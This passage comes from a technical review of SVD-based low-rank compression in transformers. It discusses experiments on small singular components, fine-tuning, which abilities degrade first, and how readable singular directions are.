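The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how small components can carry more information than larger ones. As with activation-aware ranking, a small component can contribute more to the output than a larger one if its inputs are strong enough. A transformer might well shrink its response to a very strong input direction to keep it from dominating the others, and still use the reduced signal.

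The key and value matrices are square in Pythia, and only their large components are outliers. In Llama 3.1 8B, these matrices have four times as many inputs as outputs, and some of their small components are outliers too. For matrices with more inputs than outputs, which include down projections, the argument above applies to output directions. It doesn't explain why the small components' input directions overlap with the activations.

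Results from other blocks also don't fully fit the explanation. In block 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest components overlapped with the inputs in every type of matrix except the attention output, including the square query matrix. In block 15 of Pythia, the down projection did not show this overlap. Staats and colleagues suspect that Llama's down projection lacks small outliers in block 10 because it follows a gate, which may make some weights redundant. But every block of Llama has the same kind of gate, including block 5, where the down projection's smallest components did overlap with the inputs. Shape probably makes small outliers easier to produce and detect without determining where they occur.

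### Removing one tenth at a time

To test directly whether the model needs these components, Staats and colleagues sorted the components of each matrix in Pythia 410M by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then removed one group from every matrix of one type, such as every up projection, and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

Removing the largest tenth of components did the most harm for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller components did steadily less harm, as plain SVD assumes. In the up and down projections, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing tenths from the middle of the spectrum, so at least some of the small MLP components line up with directions the model uses.

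The Pythia experiment also agrees with the jump that Hsu and colleagues saw in BERT, but narrows down its source. They removed each tenth of the components from every matrix in the transformer at once, whereas the Pythia experiment separates the MLP from attention. However, the Pythia model has only 410 million parameters, and for Llama 3.1 8B the paper reports spectra and overlaps but no removal test.

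A random-looking component isn't necessarily safe to remove either. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs in ten classes. They trained every layer of one network, but froze the first two layers of the other at their random initial weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one reached 46%. They then removed components from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the sum of the singular values was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50%, but the partly frozen one dropped to chance.

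The frozen layers contained nothing learned, yet the later layers had come to depend on their exact outputs. Departures from the Marchenko–Pastur law can therefore show where training changed a matrix, but agreement with the law doesn't show that the components can be removed without harming the model. The attention output matrix may be an example. It looked closest to random in all three language models, and removing its components did relatively little harm in Pythia. In other models, however, the rank search by Chavan and colleagues left it uncompressed almost half the time.

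### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes the importance of small components by training BERT on BoolQ's yes/no questions. They removed a tenth of the components from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning.

Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning changed the final accuracy by no more than the variation between five random seeds. Removing the same tenth after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply. The largest tenth mattered in both cases, and removing it after fine-tuning left the model close to guessing. In the published version, Staats and colleagues report that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

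Some researchers conclude that small components matter mainly once a model has been fine-tuned. This would reconcile the results of Hsu and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT before removing components, with those of Sharma and colleagues, who used models with no further fine-tuning.

The experiment is good evidence that a fine-tuned BERT depends on its smallest components. It is weaker evidence that they were unimportant before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could repair the damage when they were removed beforehand but not when they were removed afterwards. The Pythia result also casts doubt on their being unimportant before fine-tuning, since that model had only been pretrained and its smallest MLP components already mattered for perplexity. A fairer comparison would remove the components from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, with no further training, and test each on text or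 tasks it could already handle.

The reconciliation is also incomplete. LASER truncates one chosen matrix, usually in a late layer, which differs from removing components throughout the model. When Chen and colleagues applied LASER to Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version gained about as much as the base version with one worked example in the prompt. If fine-tuning had made the trailing components of that matrix essential, LASER should have helped the tuned model less.

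### From fine-tuning to alignment

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Staats and colleagues extended this result to alignment training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If alignment training also works through the smallest components, compressing an aligned model could erase its alignment. They suggested this might also explain LASER's gains, because alignment can make a model worse at some tasks. The published abstract no longer mentions alignment.

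This extension is a conjecture. Answering BoolQ questions isn't alignment, and none of the paper's experiments measured refusals or similar behaviour before and after truncation. The explanation of LASER's gains also fails for GPT-J, which had most of the large gains, because that model had no alignment training to undo.

Fine-tuning plausibly has a larger relative effect on small components. In the BERT model that Hsu and colleagues examined, the largest tenth of components were on average nearly eight times the size of the smallest tenth, so a change of a given size alters the small ones by a much larger proportion. But that would be true of almost any further training, and it doesn't mean that the small components store most of what the model learns.

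Two adapter methods from 2024 give indirect evidence because they start fine-tuning from opposite ends of the singular-value spectrum. A standard LoRA adapter adds a new pair of thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix and trains only the pair. PiSSA builds the pair from the weight matrix's leading components and freezes the trailing ones. MiLoRA does the reverse, on the theory that the trailing components hold less important information, so changing them should disturb less of the model's existing knowledge.

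PiSSA and MiLoRA both outperformed standard LoRA in the reported results. If useful fine-tuning had to take place in the trailing components, PiSSA should have done badly. But these results don't show where the changes end up, because the thin matrices can move to other directions during training. PiSSA's advantage may also come partly from faster learning. The update to a product AB grows with the sizes of A and B, and PiSSA's thin matrices start out large, whereas one of LoRA's starts at zero. MiLoRA's success is consistent with fine-tuning being able to use the trailing components, but it is not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning favours them.

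### Small directions outside the MLP

Work on the unembedding also suggests that small components can matter. This matrix turns the final residual stream into logits, the scores for each token in the vocabulary. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the parts of the residual stream that lie along the unembedding's smallest singular directions. These "dark signals" have little direct effect on the logits, but Cancedda found that they are essential for attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to places most of its weight on a default token, called the sink, which is usually the first in the text. Cancedda therefore designed filters for Llama 2 13B that keep the last of 20 bands of directions along with the leading ones.

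The result shows that later layers can depend on a signal that looks negligible in the logits. It is not direct evidence about the trailing components of MLP matrices, because an MLP can write to these directions through a component of any size.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) found a more direct effect on the prediction. The experiments used ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu took the residual stream after the last block and replaced its component along the smallest 5% of the unembedding's singular directions with that component's average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions.

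The changes along the smallest directions moved the logits less than the random ones did. Yet in every model, they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average, and they raised the loss several times as much too. The explanation lies in which tokens each measure counts. Let δₜ be the change in the logit of token t, pₜ its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The squared distance that the logits move, ignoring any shift shared by all tokens, is

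D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δᵤ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens t and u. For small changes, the change in the prediction (its KL divergence from the original) is approximately

F = ½ Σ pₜpᵤ (δₜ − δᵤ)²

D weights every pair of tokens equally, although nearly all pairs consist of implausible next tokens, while F gives almost all its weight to pairs of plausible ones. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/2 each to "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to two implausible tokens gives the same D, but F is almost zero.

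A direction has a small singular value if the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it, even if the most likely tokens differ considerably along it. Xu found that they often do. The bottom band contained several times the expected 5% of the difference between the two most probable tokens, and 85–99% of the excess change in the prediction involved those two tokens. However, the bottom band changed the prediction more than a random change of equal length in only 47–68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the excess loss.

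Xu cites two studies suggesting a smaller effect, in which removing these directions at the final layer barely affected token rankings or task accuracy. But when Xu removed the directions defined by one of those studies in Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable token changed more often than it did with random removals of equal length. Different prompts and scoring may explain part of the disagreement.

Dropping the smallest 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's components raised the loss more than dropping random directions in all ten models. Dropping the components with the least expected effect on the prediction raised the loss less than random truncation in every model at the 10% and 20% cuts. The whitening used in SVD-LLM did better still in most models, although it uses only the inputs and the logits. At the 20% cut, it kept part of the space that plain SVD discards.

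## Which abilities are lost first?

Most tests of low-rank compression can't show whether a model loses facts, language or reasoning first. *AA-SVD* is typical in measuring perplexity on three text collections and accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and mathematics. None of these requires the model to recall a fact without answer options or to write out several steps of reasoning. MathQA, the mathematics test, has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%. In *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)*, LLaMA-7B scores only 23.2% on it after SVD-LLM's whitening removes 20% of the parameters, so removing more can hardly lower the score.

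The same model's other scores give some indication of which abilities are lost first. When the cut deepened from 20% to 40%, the model kept 57% of the margin over guessing it still had at 20% on ARC-Easy (school science) and 56% on PIQA (everyday physical tasks). It kept only 41% on HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) and 34% on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). So it lost a larger share of its margin on the two tests closest to language understanding than on the science questions.

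### Facts, grammar and reasoning in Mistral-7B

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested the three abilities more directly in *Beyond Variance*, using six models with at least 3 billion parameters. Their baseline keeps the directions along which a layer's inputs vary most on C4 text and ignores the rest. They describe compression by the share of rank kept. Keeping half the rank of every matrix in Mistral-7B's blocks and storing each matrix as two factors would remove about 30% of the blocks' parameters, but they report a larger memory saving, from 14.2 to 8.1 GB.

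Their alternative also uses gradients, as Fisher weighting does. Let x be a layer's input, g the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and P the projection onto the directions kept. To a first approximation, dropping the rest of the input changes the loss by −gᵀ(I − P)x, so they aim to minimise the average of

(gᵀ(I − P)x)²

To make the problem solvable, the method replaces an average over products of inputs and gradients with a product of separate averages, including the average of xgᵀ. This approximation is a heuristic. If inputs and gradients were uncorrelated, the average of xgᵀ would be zero and the method would rank all directions equally, even if the loss depended strongly on some of them.

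| Mistral-7B | Intact | Half rank, by variance | Half rank, Fisher-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 5.24 | 6.12 | 5.65 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 84.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 62.3% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Single facts (LAMA) | 54.1% | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| Multi-step problems (BBH) | 49.8% | 41.2% | 45.5% |

Shihab and colleagues conclude that variance-based truncation preserves grammar and discards facts. Their data support the claim about grammar. In BLiMP, the task is to identify which of two similar sentences is grammatical, so guessing scores 50%. The truncated model kept 94% of its margin over guessing on BLiMP, compared with 71% on MMLU. But the results don't show that factual knowledge is lost before reasoning, because scores fell by 17% on both MMLU, which tests knowledge, and BBH, which tests reasoning. Perplexity also rose by 17%.

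The Fisher-aligned method recovered 58% of the points lost on MMLU and 67% of those lost on LAMA, which both test knowledge, and 50% of those lost on BBH, which tests reasoning. A simpler gradient weighting recovered about a third on the two knowledge tests and a fifth on BBH, so gradients helped with reasoning too, though somewhat less. The intact Mistral-7B already beat Llama 2 13B on both knowledge tests, so the paper's claim that the compressed 7B model matches the intact 13B model at recalling facts is less impressive than it sounds.

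Accuracy fell much more on some kinds of fact than on others. It dropped from 92.5% to 88.3% on category facts (a sparrow is a bird), from 51.3% to 40.2% on locations, from 52.8% to 35.8% on quantities such as populations, and from 54.2% to 32.1% on dates of birth and death. The paper's text reports smaller drops than its table for dates (18.2 points instead of 22.1) and quantities (15.8 instead of 17.0).

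There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. When Shihab and colleagues compressed one layer at a time, LAMA accuracy fell below 30% for some layers between 15 and 25. It is hard to explain why this is worse than the 42.8% from compressing every layer to the same rank. Variance-based truncation at half rank also gave Llama 3 8B a perplexity of 6.45, whereas Thoma and colleagues got a worse perplexity of 8.04 with carefully chosen ranks and 20% of the parameters removed. The Fisher-aligned method's advantage on MMLU at half rank was oddly uniform, at exactly 5.6 points in four of the other five models.

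### Stretching and flattening the spectrum

Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed the spectra of MLP matrices without removing any component. They replaced each singular value σᵢ with

σᵢ′ = G (σᵢ / G)^(1 + α)

where G is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A positive α stretches the spectrum, making large values larger and small ones smaller. A negative α flattens it. The singular vectors and G stay the same. In the two-by-two example with singular values 4 and 2, an α of 0.2 gives 4.29 and 1.87, while −0.2 gives 3.73 and 2.14.

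The same α has very different effects in different matrices. In the last up projection of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 12 times G, so an α of −0.15 shrinks it by 31%. Flattening also lowers a matrix's Frobenius norm, so some of its effect could come from weakening the MLP as a whole. Testing this would require a comparison with plain rescaling.

Luan and colleagues changed every up and down projection in five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They left the gate projections alone and did no retraining. They tested nine values of α from −0.2 to 0.2 on 118 subtasks from four benchmarks. Another language model rated how much each subtask depends on factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning, giving three weights that add up to one. They then fitted the change in each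 subtask's score as

w_F(b_Fα + c_Fα²) + w_L(b_Lα + c_Lα²) + w_D(b_Dα + c_Dα²)

where the w's are the weights and the b's and c's describe how each ability responds to α.

Strong stretching lowered all three fitted abilities, language and deduction most consistently. Stretching is closer to truncation than flattening is because it shrinks the trailing components, though it also enlarges the leading ones. Moderate flattening sometimes raised factual scores, but the pattern depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest flattening lowered the fitted factual score by 19 points and the language score by 18.

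The fit explains only 26% of the variance in score changes across the 118 subtasks, and answer format probably distorts it. The intact Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 69.0% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, but only 34.5% on MMLU-Redux, an easier test with four. Lack of knowledge can't plausibly explain the lower score on the easier test, so many of the model's answers must have failed the scoring rules. MMLU-Redux supplies 57 of the 118 subtasks, including most of this model's largest "factual" gains. The same problem affects the largest gain on a deductive subtask, a BBH puzzle about when someone could have visited a place, where Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 2.4% to 52.4% and Qwen3 8B from 8.0% to 58.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so poor deduction is not the main reason for the intact models' low scores.

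### The rise on GSM8K

Flattening produced one very large gain, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 32.4% to 55.1% at α = −0.15 when the model was told to answer without showing its working.

| Llama 3.1 8B | α = −0.15 (flatter) | Intact | α = 0.15 (steeper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | 55.1% | 32.4% | 25.0% |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 75.2% | 80.7% | 75.7% |
| MATH-500, direct answer | 22.2% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
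| MATH-500, written reasoning | 35.4% | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science), direct answer | 78.9% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 38.3% | 59.3% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 44.7% | 36.4% |
| BBH | 44.2% | 45.1% | 40.7% |

Luan and colleagues picked the best α using the test questions, which inflates the gain a little. This selection can't account for most of the gain, because the test has 1,319 questions and the standard error is only about 1.4 points. Accuracy also rose at the neighbouring settings, to 41.6% at −0.05 and 50.6% at −0.1. But the useful range is narrow, since accuracy fell to 24.8% at −0.2, below the intact model's.

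Format errors stayed at zero throughout, and wrong answers fell from 67.6% to 44.9%. Luan and colleagues take this as a sign of better answers and not just cleaner formatting. However, the scoring program takes the boxed answer or, if there is none, the last number in the output. Almost any output containing a number is therefore scored as right or wrong rather than as a format error, so the lack of format errors is only weak evidence that the style of the answers stayed the same.

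The most likely explanation is that the flattened model wrote out its working more often, despite the instruction. The 256-token limit left room for this, and Llama 3.1 8B is far more accurate when it shows its working. The instruction doesn't seem to have reliably prevented working in other models either. Qwen3 8B scored 84.5% when told to answer directly, which would be remarkable without any working. (It scored only 30.6% when told to reason, because 89% of those answers hit the length limit.) The published diagnostics for the direct-answer runs don't include answer length, which would show whether the models wrote out their working.

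Flattening did not make the model better at mathematics. At the setting with the largest direct-answer gain, accuracy with written reasoning fell on both mathematics tests. The best GSM8K score with written reasoning was 83.7%, a gain of three points, at α = −0.05. LASER's gains came from removing trailing components, whereas flattening makes them larger relative to the leading ones. It is easier to explain how opposite changes could both help if they alter the model's style of answering than if they uncover hidden ability.

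### Reasoning under pruning and quantisation

Outside low-rank methods, the strongest evidence that reasoning is lost first comes from *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), which compared pruning, quantisation and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the original) on more than 40 datasets. When the pruning method Wanda set half of the individual weights in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, the model kept an average of 84% of its original scores on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests.

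Some of that gap comes from guessing, which earns points on the multiple-choice knowledge tests but almost none on GSM8K and MATH-500. The second column of numbers below corrects the MMLU scores for guessing.

| Share of the intact score kept | MMLU, raw | MMLU, margin over guessing | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT | 79% | 64% | 48% | 28% |
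| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Low-Rank Clone | 90% | 85% | 74% | 21% |

For Wanda, the correction reduces the gap between MMLU and GSM8K from 41 points to 17. For GPTQ it changes nothing, since the MMLU score barely moved while the MATH-500 score fell by a third. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small quantisation errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. For example, if the chance of getting each step right drops from 99% to 95%, the chance of solving a one-step problem drops by only four points, but the chance of solving a ten-step problem drops from 90% to 60%.

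Low-Rank Clone is the only low-rank method in the comparison. It uses low-rank projections of the original weights to build a smaller model, then trains that model on 20 billion tokens. Its weak score on MATH-500 reflects the training as much as the rank, so it isn't evidence about the effect of truncation alone.

Calibration text made a large difference to the pruned models. SparseGPT normally uses web text from C4 to choose which weights to remove. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the pruned Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55% with no loss on the knowledge tests. Quantised models did not benefit. Rausch and colleagues found that low-rank methods show the same sensitivity on GSM8K. A model compressed using web text may therefore look worse at reasoning partly because the calibration text did not lead the method to preserve that ability.

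Refusals and truthfulness need separate tests. Von Rad and colleagues found that truthfulness roughly tracked the abilities a compressed model kept, but safety scores did not. Luan and colleagues saw changes on similar tests, but these varied by model and were each measured on only 100 prompts.

### A shared order of failure

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) argue that much of the disagreement comes from comparing tasks with different answer formats. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, none of which was low-rank truncation. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing hidden units and deleting layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ.

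They asked the questions of 16 tasks in four formats: choosing among options, writing the bare answer, writing it in a JSON template, and writing it twice. For each combination, they modelled the share of the margin over guessing that survives as

exp(−n h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of that task in that format. If some damage leaves 80% of the margin for a task with n = 1, it leaves 64% for n = 2 and 41% for n = 4.

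Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order however the model was damaged. The orders under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90, and the order under compression had a correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage. Across models, the order was also similar for both pruning methods, but not for GPTQ, where the correlation was 0.095.

The best predictor of a task's fragility was the answer gap, the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one in the intact model. If damage shifts this gap by a random amount, the model still answers correctly as long as the shift is smaller than the gap. In the data, fragility was roughly proportional to one over the gap squared, so halving the gap makes a task about four times as fragile. The intact model's accuracy was a weaker predictor in most models.

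By this measure, some kinds of factual recall are more robust than others. Naming the capitals of well-known countries was among the most robust tasks in every model, while MMLU's knowledge questions were more fragile than average. Among facts that the intact model recalled correctly, those with rare answers were lost first. LASER's gains on rare facts are consistent with this, since they came from questions that the intact model got wrong.

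The answer format affected how fragile a model's performance was under compression as much as the task did. Writing the bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it from options, and writing it twice was 6.5 times as fragile. Wang and Bagci could recompute 13 published rankings of which abilities fail first. In nine of them, the differences between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed after correcting for guessing or comparing tasks in the same format.

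But format doesn't fully explain why reasoning is fragile. With the format held fixed, each extra number in a sum made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage that Wang and Bagci could test. Tasks with longer written answers, such as GSM8K and coding, didn't rank consistently by fragility, and in three of four models GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under random noise. They therefore limit their claims to short answers.

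### Does the order apply to truncation?

If truncation error shifts answer gaps roughly at random, low-rank models should lose abilities in the same order. The *AIR* scores are consistent with this: WinoGrande has one of the smallest answer gaps of the 16 tasks, and its score fell much faster than that of PIQA, which has a larger gap. The robustness of category facts in Mistral-7B is also consistent, if the model's high accuracy on them reflects large gaps. However, the intact model's accuracy doesn't fully explain the losses, because dates, quantities and locations all started between 51% and 55% and lost 41%, 32% and 22% of their scores respectively. Dates and quantities may have rarer answers, or, as Shihab and colleagues believe, the compressed matrices may have stored them in directions with little variance.

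Truncation is also less random than noise, because it removes whole directions, and activation-aware methods choose those directions using a particular text. GPTQ uses calibration text too, and the order in which models lost abilities under it differed between models, so we can't assume that low-rank methods produce a shared order. Truncating the same eight models and asking the same questions would test this directly, ideally with both web text and worked mathematics for calibration.

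## Do the leading components have meanings a person can read?

Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022) that many of the leading components in GPT-2 have meanings a person can recognise. If this were true of every component of an MLP matrix, a researcher could predict what a model would lose through truncation by reading the components to be removed.

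### Turning a direction into a list of words

Their method applies the unembedding, which normally scores tokens from the final residual stream, to a singular direction d of the same width. The score of token t is wₜ · d, where wₜ is the unembedding's row for t. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction promotes most.

Each MLP matrix has one set of singular directions in the residual stream. For an up projection these are the input directions, and for a down projection they are the output directions. The other set lies in the hidden layer, where the unembedding doesn't apply.

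Each of the 24 up projections in GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 components, because the model width is 1,024. In one of these matrices, the input direction of component 3 gave mostly political words, and the input direction of component 4 gave words about online businesses. On this reading, component 3 measures how political the content of the residual stream is and passes the result to the hidden layer. The matrix as a whole gave many political words, but also words on many other topics.

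A component stays the same if the signs of both its directions are reversed, so each direction has two ends to interpret. The two ends usually represented different aspects of one topic, but one attention head had fire at one end and ice at the other. The first component of a matrix was rarely informative, because the tokens at its two ends tended to be the most and least frequent ones.

### How many components looked readable

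Millidge and Black hand-labelled the first 40 components of every up projection in GPT-2 Medium, 960 components that took about six hours. They counted a component as readable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected components that mixed several themes. The readable share rose almost steadily with depth. Few components were readable in the first five or so blocks, but about 70–80% of the top 50 were in the later ones. Within a matrix, readability was low for the first component, highest for the ones just after it, and then declined. By about the hundredth component, the top tokens tended to form meaningless lists.

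Millidge and Black also automated the labelling by having GPT-3 propose a theme for each list and then check it with a separate prompt. This covered the first 30 components of the up and down projections in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The share of readable components often rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in later ones. Within matrices, however, it stayed at about 70–80% from the first component to the thirtieth, which did not match the pattern in the hand labels. They call this a major inconsistency and warn that GPT-3 tended to find themes where there were none.

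Both methods found the rise with depth, so it is more trustworthy than any exact percentage. Random matrices gave no visible themes, so the unembedding alone doesn't produce them. A stricter control would use random mixtures of a trained matrix's leading directions. If the mixtures were just as readable, the meaning would belong to the group of directions rather than to the individual components.

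Even taken at face value, these results don't show what a model loses under ordinary truncation. Saving 20% of the memory of a GPT-2 Medium MLP matrix means keeping about 655 components and dropping the last 369, all of which are in the part of the spectrum where the word lists make no sense.

### MLP matrices, attention heads and single removals

Millidge and Black decomposed the product of each attention head's value and output matrices, which has a rank of only 64 in GPT-2 Medium. A head's directions often covered different aspects of one broad subject. In one head of layer 22, separate directions corresponded to writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The directions of an MLP matrix covered many unrelated subjects, though each direction usually covered only one. They also stayed readable further down the spectrum than those of attention heads. The method worked much less well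 on the product of the query and key matrices, which determines where a head attends.

To test whether a label describes what a component does, they subtracted that component, σuvᵀ, from its matrix. In one example, an attention head in layer 22 had one component labelled "fire" and another labelled "ice". They gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". As expected from the labels, removing the fire component lowered the word's log-probability far more than removing other components did, and removing the ice component raised it. However, removing one component from a single head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. They attributed this to processing being spread across the network.

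### When the word list predicts the effect

Reading a direction through the unembedding assumes that later blocks leave its effect largely unchanged. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this assumption in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They added output directions of the down projections to the residual stream and compared the resulting changes in the final token scores with the scores that the unembedding assigns to the same directions.

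| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | Rank correlation between predicted and actual changes |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.91 |

The word list is a good guide to what a direction does in the last layer, but it is almost useless in the first six layers because later blocks transform the signal before it reaches the output. This helps explain why readability rises with depth in GPT-2. An early component with a meaningless word list may still have a clear function that output words don't describe.

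The directions in this test came from separate SVDs of blocks of about 512 columns, which Manvi and Tajreen recommend over an SVD of the whole matrix. In the five layers they list, a direction from the whole matrix held on average only 1.2–1.6% more of the down projection's output energy than a random direction. A block-wise direction held on average 11–17% more in four of those layers and 1.3% more in the last.

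That comparison is misleading. Under the default settings, each method supplies 36 directions. The whole-matrix directions are orthogonal, so their shares can add up to at most 100%, or an average of 2.8% each. The block-wise directions may be near-copies of one another, and at 12% each their shares would add up to more than 400%. On these figures, the 36 whole-matrix directions are only 1.6% of the matrix's 2,304 components but together hold roughly half of the output energy, whether or not a person can interpret them.

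### Detector–effector units

A word list is the same for every input, so it can't show when a component is active. To address this, Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, treat each component of an MLP matrix as a detector–effector unit and score its direct contribution to a particular prediction. One singular vector, the detector, responds to a pattern in the input, and the strength of the match determines how much of the other vector, the effector, the unit writes.

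For a down projection, a direct contribution has a simple form. If h is the vector of hidden activations, component i adds

σᵢ (vᵢ · h)(wₜ · uᵢ)

to the score of token t, ignoring the final normalisation. The last factor is the token's place in the word list, and the middle one is the detector's response to the current input. A component with a perfectly readable effector contributes nothing if its detector doesn't respond. The contributions of all the components add up exactly to the layer's direct effect on that token (apart from any bias term), and computing them requires no training. Xue and Andrzejak report that their method is orders of magnitude more efficient than approaches that train a second network to explain the first, such as sparse autoencoders.

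On the GPT-2 family, the method identified what Xue and Andrzejak call dominant functional pathways. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that the method needed only a few top-ranked components to recover the target prediction. The ranking makes this easier because it selects the components that add the most to the target's score. If four components add 3, 2, −1 and −2 to that score, the full layer adds 2 but the top two alone add 5. A researcher could select directions from a random basis in the same way.

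Yan and colleagues included a random orthogonal basis as a control in their experiment on the layer 8 down projection of GPT-2 Small. They looked for small sets of units that would preserve the model's behaviour on a task, or destroy it when removed. Singular components and random directions both needed more connections than a factorisation into sparse matrices did. Counting connections penalises any dense basis, since each singular component connects all 3,072 hidden numbers to all 768 numbers of the residual stream. But it does show that a few components can still form a large and complicated circuit.

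### Which directions does a task need?

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) searched for the singular directions that GPT-2 Small uses on three simple tasks. In indirect object identification, the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it should give an end year for an event that is later than the start year. In the pronoun task, it should produce "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person.

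The method gives every singular direction in the attention and MLP matrices a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(original prediction ‖ masked prediction) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first term keeps the model's behaviour the same and the second turns off as many directions as possible. In most matrices, turning a direction off means giving it the input from an altered prompt with a different answer, rather than deleting it. The experiment therefore finds the directions that carry information about the answer, but the others may still be necessary for the model to work at all.

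| Task, GPT-2 Small | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, intact → masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 77% → 75% | 86% |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked model's top answer is the same as the intact model's. Ahmad and colleagues say that pruning over 95% of the directions had minimal impact on the last two tasks. That is fair for pronouns but doubtful for greater-than, where only a third of the answers matched. (Many years are correct on that task, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.)

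The selected directions preserved the model's predictions much better than the ones with the largest singular values, so singular value is evidently a poor guide to which directions matter for a particular task. In one attention head that is important for identifying indirect objects, the 28th direction, which responds to people's names, had a mask value of 0.97. The first direction, which responds to the opening token of any text, had a mask value of only 0.53. Ahmad and colleagues inferred these meanings from how the directions responded to the prompts rather than from word lists, which let them interpret query and key matrices too.

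### A readable direction that the task ignores

A theme in a word list can mislead a reader into assuming that the model uses it. Ahmad and colleagues found a clear example in an attention head of the last layer. Its leading direction has a singular value of 22, more than twice that of any other pronoun direction they list, and its top tokens include "herself", "her" and "She". Yet its average activation was almost the same for prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774), so it could not help the model choose a pronoun, and its mask value fell almost to zero. A direction in layer 10 has a similar word list and a singular value of only 9, but its activation averaged −0.27 for men and 0.65 for women, and training kept it.

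Redundancy creates the opposite problem, because removing a component can have little effect if others have the same function. The masks partly avoid this by turning off all the unselected directions together, so a duplicate among them can't supply information from the original prompt. But the penalty also encourages training to drop duplicates, so a direction with a low mask value may be redundant rather than irrelevant. In one head on the greater-than task, three directions each gave the highest attention to the relevant year digits in more than 90% of prompts. Two of them had mask values of 1, and the third had a value near zero.

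Ahmad and colleagues also replaced each pronoun direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. This switched 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the change raised these shares to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five reversed every prediction.

Ahmad and colleagues describe the control as perfect, but that depends on the amplification. A direction whose word list favours "she" will raise the score of "she" if someone adds enough of it just before the unembedding, whatever the model normally does with it. The unamplified swap is better evidence because it uses activations of a natural size, but it worked well only one way. All the directions were in attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues also learned masks for the MLP matrices, but they ran no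 such swap on MLP components.

### Superposition and the orthogonality of singular directions

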